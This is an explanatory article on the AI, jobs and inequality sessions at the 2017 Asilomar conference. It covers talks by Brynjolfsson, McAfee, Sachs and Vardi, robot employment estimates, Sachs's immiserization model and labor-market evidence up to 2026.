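# AI, jobs and economic inequality at the 2017 Asilomar conference

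## What were the economics sessions at Asilomar, and who spoke?

The economics sessions at Asilomar were a keynote talk and a three-hour afternoon program on automation, jobs and income, held on Friday 6 January 2017. They were part of Beneficial AI 2017, the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, California, from 5 to 8 January. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University gave the main economic talks. All three expected AI to raise total output but saw no guarantee that most people would get a share of it, and they thought policy would decide the outcome. The conference is better known for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. Two of them concern how widely people should share in AI's benefits and in the wealth it creates.

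### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Economics was one theme of the 2017 Asilomar conference, alongside human-level AI, superintelligence and law. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, called the meeting. The institute funds research and runs conferences, and it tries to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. It wrote in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that the meeting's purpose was to "discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". Before the meeting, the organizers condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list of principles and surveyed the attendees about it.

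The institute had already taken up this theme at its first AI conference, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. That conference opened with a review talk on each of four subjects, and Brynjolfsson gave the one on economics. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), a three-hour session the same afternoon covered how to reap the economic gains from AI while limiting "unwanted side-effects on the labor market". McAfee, James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford spoke at the session.

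Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) then drafted a research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with input from the people who had been in San Juan. It formed the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Economic impact comes first among the agenda's short-term priorities, ahead of law and ethics and the engineering of reliable software. The agenda calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and with what effect on the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and information workers. It also calls for research on which markets, such as insurance and finance, AI might disrupt, and on whether gross domestic product per head would still be a usable measure in a heavily automated economy.

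Russell and colleagues proposed studying the pros and cons of policies such as education reform, apprenticeships, infrastructure projects that need many workers, and changes to the minimum wage, taxes and the safety net. They also wrote, "Unemployment is not the same as leisure." People without jobs tend to be unhappy and isolated, but some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar, have not needed to work for their economic security. The researchers wanted to know what makes such groups flourish, when they do.

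The Future of Life Institute paid for some of this work. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million for 37 research teams in 2015, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. At least two of the grants, together roughly 2 percent of the money, concerned jobs. One, of $76,318, went to Michael Webb of Stanford. The institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy* describes his project, which addressed a tension in the tax system. Technical progress depends on human effort, and people generally make less effort the more heavily the state taxes it. But as automation advances, less skilled people may need more redistribution, which would mean heavier taxes on those who are still productive.

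The other grant, of $69,000, went to Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, for a one-day summit in Washington on technology and the future of work. Vardi reported on it on Thursday 5 January, at the workshop for grant recipients that preceded the conference. He had little progress to report. His slides, *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (Vardi 2017), record two postponements, which he attributed to politics in Washington. They end with him asking the audience whether people now widely accepted that automation was hurting workers. The summit should concentrate on showing the harm if they did not, and could otherwise go straight to the policy response.

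How much jobs mattered to the organizers is debatable. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a participant joked that the conference had sandwiched an afternoon on superintelligence between respectable topics such as automation so that AI researchers could attend without embarrassment. The joke may be partly true, and the size of the grants is consistent with it. Still, the institute had put economics first on its short-term agenda two years earlier, and in 2017 it gave the subject the first working afternoon of the conference.

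### Brynjolfsson's keynote

The talks began on Friday morning under the heading of progress since the Puerto Rico conference. After a welcome from Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the institute, Brynjolfsson, the sessions' leading economic speaker, spoke first, ahead of three AI researchers and a law professor. Brynjolfsson was a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, director of the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, and co-author with McAfee of *The Second Machine Age*, a book on digital technology and work. He had also sat on the scientific organizing committee for both the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences.

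Erik Brynjolfsson's slides, *AI and the Economy* (2017), cite John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning of a "new disease" that he called technological unemployment, meaning joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Machines have always put some people out of work, so vanished jobs are evidence of technological unemployment only if new jobs arrive too slowly to make up for them. Alongside Keynes's warning, Brynjolfsson gave five reasons for doubting that machines will replace human workers as they replaced horses. He considers himself a "mindful optimist", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017), and his slides contrast this with being an unconditional optimist.

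Part of the keynote covered what had changed since the 2015 meeting, much of it institutional. By Brynjolfsson's count, the White House had produced two reports on AI and held four workshops. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had a report on information technology and the workforce on the way. AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, had issued a report looking ahead to AI in 2030. Brynjolfsson's group at MIT had 35 research projects under way, and the American Economic Association was holding a session on AI at its annual meeting that weekend.

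He also thought that economists had changed their minds, or at least their tone. One slide, titled "From Lonely Voices to a Growing Chorus", quotes Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2015 (the slide gives 2016), as saying that robots are a far greater threat than globalization. It quotes Lawrence Katz, editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, as saying that automation had been much more important over the long haul, but omits what Katz was comparing it with. The slide also includes a statistical estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how much robots had reduced American workers' employment and wages, and the bleak conclusion of a theoretical model by Sachs and co-authors.

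This is only suggestive evidence of a shift in the profession. Two of the four items are remarks, one is a model, and the only measurement is of robots already at work, from which economists can learn little about software that could do office jobs. Brynjolfsson also chose sources that agreed with each other. A friend of the Slate Star Codex author raised a similar doubt about the audience, since economists who go to AI conferences may not be typical of economists. The growth in research activity is easier to confirm. By September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of academic economists in the United States, was holding its own conference on the subject, and the program included Sachs.

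### The afternoon program

The organizers devoted the afternoon to the question of how to grow prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose", which was also the subtitle of Brynjolfsson's slides. This goes further than the 2015 wording, which referred to side-effects on the labor market. A generous enough system of cash payments could solve the problem of income without solving the problem of purpose.

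According to Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, the first speaker was Daniela Rus, a roboticist who directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. She then joined four other technologists on a panel about how AI is automating and augmenting work: Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu; Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind; Vardi; and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

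The panel's title draws on a distinction, common throughout the debate, between automating work and augmenting it. A machine automates work when it does a task in a worker's place, and augments work when it makes the worker better or faster at a task the worker still does. The same product can do both. Software that drafts routine letters automates the drafting and may augment the lawyer who now has more time for clients. Whether a technology automates or augments work does not determine its effect on employment. An economist at the conference, whom Slate Star Codex does not name, illustrated this with horses. The stirrup made horses more useful, and their number grew. Their number kept growing after the railroad replaced them on long journeys, and fell only with the car. So a technology can take over one task and leave total demand for the worker higher than before, as long as enough other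 tasks remain.

McAfee and Sachs then gave the economists' talks. McAfee was a principal research scientist at MIT and co-director of Brynjolfsson's initiative. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017), he described how the automation of routine work had reduced the number of mid-level jobs over 40 years, and he proposed some ways to ease the strain. Sachs, an economist at Columbia, called his talk "Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy". It seems to have impressed people outside economics. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal AI researcher, said in Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017) that he had especially enjoyed it and tended to agree with much of what Sachs said. The philosopher Patrick Lin named Sachs among his favorite speakers in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017).

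The labor share, a useful term for following these talks, is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. If a country's income is 100 and its workers receive 60, the labor share is 60 percent. If new machines then raise income to 120 and total wages to 63, workers earn 5 percent more than before, but the labor share falls to 52.5 percent. Workers can therefore earn more while receiving a smaller share of income, so anyone arguing about who benefits has to specify whether they mean workers' earnings or their share.

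Economists call skills and education "human capital" and treat them as an asset that earns its owner income. It is the most important asset for people who own little else. A truck driver's experience, for example, is human capital that would lose most of its value if trucks came to drive themselves, even though the driver would be as skilled as before.

After the talks, McAfee and Sachs joined Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, on a second panel, about AI's implications for the economy and society. The program lists Schmidt under Google, but MIT CSAIL's *Summit discusses impact of machines on jobs, productivity, and the global economy* notes that he was chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Going by the affiliations on the program, neither panel included anyone from a trade union or a labor ministry.

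The afternoon ended with a conversation with Daniel Kahneman about what makes people happy. Kahneman is a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, listed under Princeton University in the program of NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. His place in an economics session makes sense given the 2015 agenda, which included the question of why people without work are so often unhappy.

### What the record consists of

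The organizers promised participants discretion. In San Juan they had kept the media out and shared nobody's statements without permission. At Asilomar they used a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), and Conn said the institute would post only videos and slides that the speakers had approved. Most speakers evidently agreed, since she expected to post almost everything. Brynjolfsson's keynote was among the first videos to appear, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

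The same policy shaped what participants wrote. Slate Star Codex gives the fullest account of the mood among the economists, most of whom seemed convinced that technological unemployment was real and already happening. It deliberately leaves out who said what, so an opinion in it may be from Sachs, Brynjolfsson or someone in the audience. The institute's own interviews name the people quoted. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Conn (2017), in *Anca Dragan Interview*, that she liked hearing about economic and policy issues around jobs as well as superintelligence. But the people interviewed had signed the Asilomar AI Principles and were talking to the conference's host, so their praise is weak evidence of how persuasive the economics was.

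The institute posted videos of the two panels and the Kahneman conversation without transcripts, and the participants attribute no argument to Rus, Ng, Suleyman, Norvig, Schmidt, Hoffman or Kahneman in their written accounts. McAfee is a partial exception. In *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (Kumar, 2016), a profile updated after the conference, Vardi quotes McAfee's closing statement that on current trends "the people will rise up before the machines do". McAfee may have said this in his talk or on the panel.

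Brynjolfsson's slides are the best written source for any of the talks, because the wording is his own. But they need care, because many consist of a quotation and a name, and he quoted people he disagreed with as well as people he agreed with. He gave a slide each to the economist Wassily Leontief, who thought that workers would be replaced as horses had been, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who pointed to the record number of jobs in the world.

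## Did the speakers expect AI to leave people without work?

Most of the speakers did not expect AI to leave people in general without work, though they thought machines had already put some people out of work. Brynjolfsson argued that workers would not become obsolete as horses did, and McAfee argued that the trends hurting middle-wage workers were reversible. But Vardi worried that AI could eventually leave most people unemployed. Slate Star Codex noticed a belief in technological unemployment among the economists. That belief is compatible with Brynjolfsson's view, since machines can put some people out of work for years without ending work for everyone. The blog's author also looked up the IGM panel, a standing poll of prominent economists, and was surprised to find that its members were uncertain but leaned toward the same belief.

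### Leontief's horses and the five replies

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973, thought that "the human worker will go the way of the horse". *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020) quotes a longer passage in which he predicted that machines would replace more and more workers and that new industries could not employ everybody who wanted a job. Engines replaced horses because they could do nearly all of a horse's work for less than a horse cost to keep. For Leontief to be right about people, machines would have to do nearly everything employers pay people for, at a cost below what people can live on.

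Brynjolfsson put up Leontief's line, asked "Why not?", and gave five answers, each with a quotation.

He first argued from history that the record number of jobs Andreessen had pointed to came after centuries of new technology and predictions of the end of work. This is the weakest of the replies. The world also had more people than ever, so the number of jobs could set a record while the share of people with jobs fell. The number of horses also kept growing after the stirrup and the railroad arrived, until the car. Slate Star Codex observed that a pessimist could say the sewing machine was like the stirrup and modern AI will be like the car.

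The stirrup made horses more useful, while the car replaced them. The railroad took over some of their work but presumably also added some, by bringing more goods and passengers to stations, from which something had to haul them. Past inventions cannot settle whether AI will complement workers, replace them or do some of both, because an invention that replaces workers could follow a long run of inventions that didn't.

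Brynjolfsson next replied that Leontief's worry rests on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. He quoted a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report, which argued that new technology lowers the cost of making a product, competition then lowers its price, buyers want more of it, and making more takes more labor.

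In an invented example, a factory makes 1,000 units with 1,000 hours of work. Automation halves the hours per unit, so the same output takes 500 hours. If sales rise to 1,400 units, the factory needs 700 hours, 300 fewer than before automation. Employment stays the same only if sales double to 2,000 units.

Whether sales double depends on the price and on the buyers. If wages were the factory's only cost, the new machine cost nothing, and competition passed the whole saving on to customers, the price would halve, and customers would have to spend as much on the product as before to keep the workers busy. If wages were instead half the cost, the price would fall by a quarter, and customers would have to spend 50 percent more than before. People might do that for air travel but hardly for table salt. The Academy's report claimed only that technical change "frequently" raises demand, which is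 about as strong a claim as the argument supports.

Customers who do not buy more salt can spend the money they saved on other things, which is where Brynjolfsson's reply about unlimited wants applies. He quoted Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that human wants are countless, and Thorstein Veblen, who reversed the proverb in 1914: "Invention is the mother of necessity." The 300 lost hours of work can therefore come back in another industry, perhaps one that does not exist yet. But unlimited wants mean only that there will always be more to produce, not necessarily that people will produce it. For example, travelers wanted far more transport after the car arrived, but horses supplied almost none of it.

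The reply about essential human skills, the things people do that machines cannot, therefore matters a good deal. Brynjolfsson supported it by quoting James Bessen of Boston University, who had noted that the United States had more bank tellers, sales clerks, receptionists and secretaries in 2009 than in 1999. This is an odd choice of evidence, because Bessen himself attributed the increase to demand, so the quotation supports the argument about prices and sales better than any claim about skills. It also covers a decade in which software could not hold a conversation. Progress in AI can undermine this reply more directly than the other four.

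The last reply was that people can change the rules. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had written in 2015 that "humans can revolt", which horses could not. McAfee's remark at Asilomar about the people rising up before the machines makes the same point less optimistically. This argument is a reason to expect voters to step in if jobs become scarce, rather than a forecast about jobs, and voters could step in by sharing out income without bringing any jobs back.

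### What robots did to local labor markets

The best evidence then available on what happens when machines take over people's tasks came from factories. One of Brynjolfsson's slides cites a prediction from the 2016 AI100 report that AI would affect "cognitive human jobs" much as automation and robotics had affected manufacturing jobs. If so, the effects of industrial robots on factory jobs are relevant to office workers too.

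Acemoglu and Restrepo studied that record across American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They scored each area's exposure to robots by combining the growth in robot use in each of 19 industries with the area's mix of industries before robots spread. An area with many car workers scored high because carmakers bought the most robots, while an area with few factories scored low. They then compared changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007 in areas with high and low scores.

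An American industry in trouble might have both bought robots and cut jobs, which would make the robots' effect on jobs look larger than it was. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States, because adoption there reflected advances in the technology more than American conditions. They also checked that employment and wages in the high-scoring areas had not already been following a different trend between 1970 and 1990. The method would still mislead if some other shock had hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States. They tested for several such shocks, including Chinese imports, and the result held.

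The draft that Brynjolfsson and others cited at Asilomar estimated that each additional robot eliminated about seven jobs, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6 percent. By those figures, if an area with 100,000 workers added 100 robots, or one per thousand workers, it would lose about 700 jobs, and a worker who would otherwise earn $40,000 a year would earn about $480 to $640 less.

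The estimates later came down, especially for wages. The working-paper version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) put the fall in wages at 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The version published in 2020 gives separate figures for the area that gets the robots and for the country as a whole.

| Estimate | Jobs lost per robot | Fall in wages per extra robot per 1,000 workers | Jobs lost per 100,000 workers with 100 more robots |
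|---|---|---|---|
| Draft cited at Asilomar | about 7 | 1.2 to 1.6% | about 700 |
| Published 2020, local effect | about 6 | 0.77% | about 600 |
| Published 2020, national effect | about 3.3 | 0.42% | about 330 |

The national effect is smaller because robots in one area help people elsewhere. Buyers across the country pay less for the goods, and owners across the country share the profits. The draft's abstract does not specify whether its figures describe the local or the national effect, but they are higher than both.

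Even the smaller figures count against the simple argument that rising demand will make up for lost jobs. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots push workers out of tasks (the displacement effect), while cheaper production raises the demand for labor in other tasks and industries (the productivity effect). They found that the displacement effect was larger, so robots reduced employment overall. They found no such losses from other information technology or from investment in machinery generally, so the comparison with cars replacing horses fits robots but not most equipment.

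The losses were modest, however. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In a workforce of roughly 130 million, at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that comes to about 430,000 jobs over 14 years.

### Hollowing out, and Vardi's case

McAfee spoke about which jobs had disappeared. In Wired's *The AI Threat Isn't Skynet. It's the End of the Middle Class* (2017), the reporter Cade Metz wrote that McAfee's data at Asilomar showed a sharp drop in the creation of middle-class jobs since the 1980s, with most new jobs at the very top or the very bottom of the pay scale. "Hollowing out" means that middle-wage jobs disappear while low-wage and high-wage jobs grow. Machines and software are good at routine work, such as assembly-line and back-office work, which used to pay a middling wage. An economy can hollow out without a rise in unemployment if, for example,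 machinists who lose their jobs find work in fast food.

Vardi had made a similar case the day before. He compared American manufacturing output with manufacturing jobs, showed how men's participation in the labor force had changed, and cited a headline from the previous day's *Wall Street Journal* about disappearing routine jobs. He made the same argument in the interview in Kumar's profile, where he said the United States had lost 8 million manufacturing jobs over thirty years. Many of those jobs paid $25 an hour with benefits, and the people who lost them either stopped looking for work or took service jobs that often paid $12 without benefits. Vardi said one in five working-class men aged 25 to 54 with no college education was not working.

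American workers had clearly suffered, but it is less clear how much of this was due to machines. When output rises and jobs fall, each worker is producing more, which is consistent with automation, but a chart of output and jobs cannot separate the effects of automation from those of imports. Metz was sure that technology was the cause and that offshoring had little to do with it. The robot estimates do not support that much confidence, because 430,000 jobs is a small part of 8 million, even allowing for the different periods. Other kinds of automation may account for some of the rest.

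Vardi made a stronger argument about timing. He accepted that technology both destroys and creates jobs but called the formula too simplistic, because the new jobs might come too slowly or require skills the displaced workers lacked. The profile also repeats Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 percent of American workers held jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn against reading such estimates as forecasts of job losses. These estimates measure which jobs machines might be able to do and leave out how other industries and occupations respond.

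### The dispute over speed

McAfee thought better education and more entrepreneurship and research could reverse the hollowing out. Metz reported that after McAfee's talk at Asilomar, several "rock stars" of AI research told him he was "underestimating the rate of change" and that AI would eliminate far more jobs, far sooner, than he expected. McAfee himself thought anyone making confident predictions about AI was "either kidding you or kidding themselves".

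The researchers were experts on how fast AI would improve, but the pace of job losses also depends on what businesses do with it. Someone has to turn a new capability into a product, and employers have to buy it, reorganize work around it, and decide whether to produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people.

The researchers' impatience about progress in AI looks justified. The Hoover Institution (2026) reported that when Condoleezza Rice asked the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li what was coming over the horizon, Li replied, "You mean in six weeks?" Workers also took up AI chatbots faster than any earlier technology. At the event where Rice and Li spoke, Brynjolfsson, by then at Stanford, described a call center where AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average within a few months, but he said gains like that would "take a while" to spread through the economy.

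In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, journalists, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Most employers in these occupations had some chatbot initiative by then, but workers who used chatbots had about the same pay and hours as comparable workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent it on other tasks in the same job. Some workers had new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

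### Young workers and the employment figures

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to leave people without work comes from Brynjolfsson himself. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with or do. The first version, from August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for changes at their firms. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

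In their summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the shortfall at 19 percent in June 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier on the same measure. (The 13 percent comes from a different calculation.) The 19 percent compares young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations, and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If each group started with 100 workers, one now has 89 and the other 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. About half the gap is growth that the more exposed occupations missed. Employers produced the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by firing them.

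In his keynote, Brynjolfsson answered Leontief by pointing to history and demand, and his data now bear on both answers. Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026) records that at Davos in January 2026 he described productivity as output divided by input, which can rise because output grows or because the number of workers shrinks. The invented factory could raise its productivity either way. In the payroll records, the declines are in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to complement their own work. Ravi Kumar S., chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, reacted to the young workers' figures with "Really?" and said that his company had hired more graduates that year than ever before. One company's hiring does not outweigh payroll records from thousands of firms, but some employers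 do choose to produce more.

It is still unclear whether AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gaps are larger in their sample than in national surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same drop among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This weakens the case that AI caused the drop but does not settle it, because about 40 percent of workers at workplaces with no chatbot policy or tools had still used chatbots at work, and because the Danish records stop in 2024, while the American gap kept widening.

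Other researchers also disagree. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, lists several of them. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, the opposite of the Danish result. Lambert and Schindler attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

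Nobody in this dispute has found mass unemployment. From late 2022 to April 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations in the Stanford sample grew by 1.1 percent a year across all ages, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample at the start, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total. More recent figures are a little worse. Nela Richardson of ADP Research reported that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2 percent lower in June 2026 than a year before, while employment in the least exposed had grown by 0.6 percent.

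Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers shed 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist took this as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) gives high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back. Investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. A rate of 4.0 percent is far from what happened to Leontief's horses, but it counts as unemployed only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out the men Vardi was worried about in 2017, who had stopped looking.

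## Who did the speakers think would gain, and what did they want done?

Sachs expected owners of capital to gain the most from AI, and he thought the children of poor and working-class families would lose outright unless governments taxed the winners. He wanted to spend the tax money on training and wage credits. Besides owners of capital, Brynjolfsson's list of likely winners included highly educated workers and a few top performers. He listed 17 kinds of policy without ranking them. McAfee put more faith in education and new businesses, and he opposed a universal basic income.

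### A larger economy with no guarantee

Brynjolfsson claimed, under the title "The Hard Truth", that digital progress enlarges the economy but "there is no economic law that everyone, or even most people, will benefit". When total income rises, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing in a market makes them do so.

Another of his slides is titled "The Great Decoupling", his and McAfee's name for the growing gap between what the economy produces and what typical workers earn. Sachs explains how the labor share changes in an undated draft, *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*. The share equals average pay divided by output per worker, so it is stable when pay and productivity grow at the same rate and falls when pay grows more slowly. For much of the twentieth century, economists treated a stable share as normal. Typical workers can also fall behind while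 the labor share is stable, if the best-paid employees receive a larger share of total wages.

Brynjolfsson's explanation was biased technical change, meaning technical progress that raises some groups' income more than others'. He distinguished three kinds.

Skill-biased change raises the demand for educated workers relative to everyone else. For example, software that handles paperwork can replace a clerk and make an analyst more productive. Sachs (2019) calculated in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income* that Americans without a bachelor's degree earned 72.7 percent of all labor income in 1975 but only 46.1 percent four decades later. Much of the fall came from more people getting degrees, which reduced the share of workers without one from 83.4 to 64.3 percent. But the figures also imply that the average pay of workers without a degree fell from about 87 percent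 to about 72 percent of the overall average.

Capital-biased change moves income from workers to the owners of machines, buildings and software. When a carmaker replaces a welder with a robot, the welder's income goes to whoever financed the robot. Sachs found that the labor share in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing combined fell from 61.7 percent in 1987 to 48.9 percent about three decades later. The share rose in professional services and government, which were harder to automate, and the economy was shifting toward professional services. He thinks these changes hid automation's effect in the national figures until about 2000.

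Superstar-biased change favors whoever is best in a market. A town's best translator can take only so many jobs, which leaves work for the second best. But another copy of translation software costs almost nothing, so a slightly better product can take most of the market. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson similarly expects a few firms with today's leading AI models to capture much of the value before typical wages rise. The labor share may not reflect this kind of inequality, because a star's salary counts as labor income.

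### Sachs's split between labor and human capital

In *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy*, presented at Asilomar, Sachs (2017) used "labor" more narrowly than official statistics do. He separated raw labor, roughly what people could earn without special training, from human capital. Official statistics count all of a surgeon's salary as labor income, but Sachs would treat most of it as a return on training.

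Sachs roughly estimated that raw labor's share of income had fallen from about 50 percent to about 30 percent over the long run of modern growth, as human and physical capital replaced it. Manual work had shrunk from around 70 percent of the labor force in 1900 to about 10 percent. People also worked far less. On an average day, 42 percent of American adults worked, for 7 hours 34 minutes each, or about 3 hours 10 minutes per adult. Sachs called these changes major gains in the quality of life, but he contrasted them with the unemployment of low-skilled workers, rising inequality and side effects such as obesity.

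Sachs described "one realistic possibility" for 2050, in which income shifts decisively against both raw labor and human capital. His slide puts a question mark after the date, so this is a scenario rather than a forecast. When demand for physical labor fell in the past, many workers or their children could protect their incomes by getting an education. If educated work lost its value too, the main protection left would be to own capital. In his 2019 paper, Sachs wrote more firmly that AI was likely to move income from medium-skilled and high-skilled workers to the owners of business capital.

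### How better robots can make later generations poorer

Sachs's case for redistribution rests on models in which technical progress leaves later generations worse off. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018) describes a simple one. In it, people work and save when young and live on their savings when old. They can invest their savings in robots, which produce goods without workers, or in ordinary machines, which need workers.

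When robots improve, savers move money out of ordinary machines. Workers then have less equipment, so each produces less and wages fall. Lower wages reduce saving, which leaves less capital of any kind for the next generation.

In an invented example that follows the model's equations, young workers earn 100 and save half, and each unit saved pays back 4 by retirement. Robots then improve, the payback rises to 5, and the wage falls to 80.

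| Generation | Wage | Grant | Spent when young | Saved | Spent when old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired before robots improved | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Worked before, retired after | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Worked after, no tax | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Worked after, with tax and grant | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 230 |

The only generation that gains is the one that earned the old wage and collected the new return. Later generations spend less when young and no more when old. Total output rises from 300 to 330 when the robots improve, then falls to 280 as the lower saving takes effect. A tax of 20 on each retiree, paid as a grant to each young worker, keeps saving at 50 and output at 330. Every generation is then better off than before the robots improved.

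Later generations lose only if ε/(1−ε) is greater than 1−φ, where ε is the share of income in traditional firms that goes to machines and 1−φ is the fraction of income that people save. In the example, ε is one half, so ε/(1−ε) is 1, while 1−φ is 0.5. If ε were one third, the two sides would be equal and later generations would break even. If ε were smaller still, they would gain without any tax.

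This version leaves out inheritance, which Sachs added in his talk and draft. Rich families leave a larger fraction of their income to their children than poor families do. In the example, a retiree with an extra 50 from better robots could leave 25 to her daughter, more than the 20 the daughter loses in wages. A worker whose parents own nothing loses the 20, saves less, and has less to leave to his own children. Sachs therefore told the conference that the big losers would be the children of the poor and working class.

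Brynjolfsson had quoted a bleaker conclusion in his keynote, that without redistribution "smart machines can mean long-term misery for all". He credited it to "Jeff Sachs et al., 2016". The source is most likely *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, with Sachs as fourth author. They asked whether people who lose good jobs could become unable to buy what smart machines produce, and found that in their model everyone could end up worse off in the long run. The phrase "long-term misery" goes back to *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* by Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), where the losers are today's relatively unskilled children and all their descendants.

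"For all" is the most doubtful part of the quotation, because it depends on who saves. In Sachs's two-generation model workers save, so lower wages leave the economy short of capital. *Yes, we should fear the robot revolution*, from The Unassuming Economist, describes an International Monetary Fund model in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. If robots can replace workers perfectly, that economy grows forever, the rich get richer every year, and the real wage ends up 13.4 percent lower. In the model's main version wages recover, but this "can easily take generations". Both models support Sachs's worry about inequality, but only his gives a reason to expect the owners' descendants to suffer too.

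### Workers' share since the conference

Workers' share of American income has kept falling since 2017. It reached a record low of 52.8 percent in the spring of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The newsletter Popular Information reports that the share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and that records began in 1947. These figures count all pay as labor income, so they cannot confirm Sachs's estimate of 30 percent for raw labor.

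In the third quarter of 2026 the labor share was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the same twelve months, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. By Sachs's arithmetic, hourly pay therefore rose only about 0.5 percent, measured against the prices of what businesses sell, so pay was still decoupling from productivity.

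A broader measure looks worse. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers' pay and benefits made up less than half of national income.

AI cannot explain most of this decline, because most of it came before generative AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad among the causes, and names automation and potentially AI as more recent ones. In his 2019 paper, Sachs considered similar alternative explanations, including monopoly power, and judged automation the most important cause. His industry figures make that plausible, but imports and weaker unions also hit manufacturing hardest.

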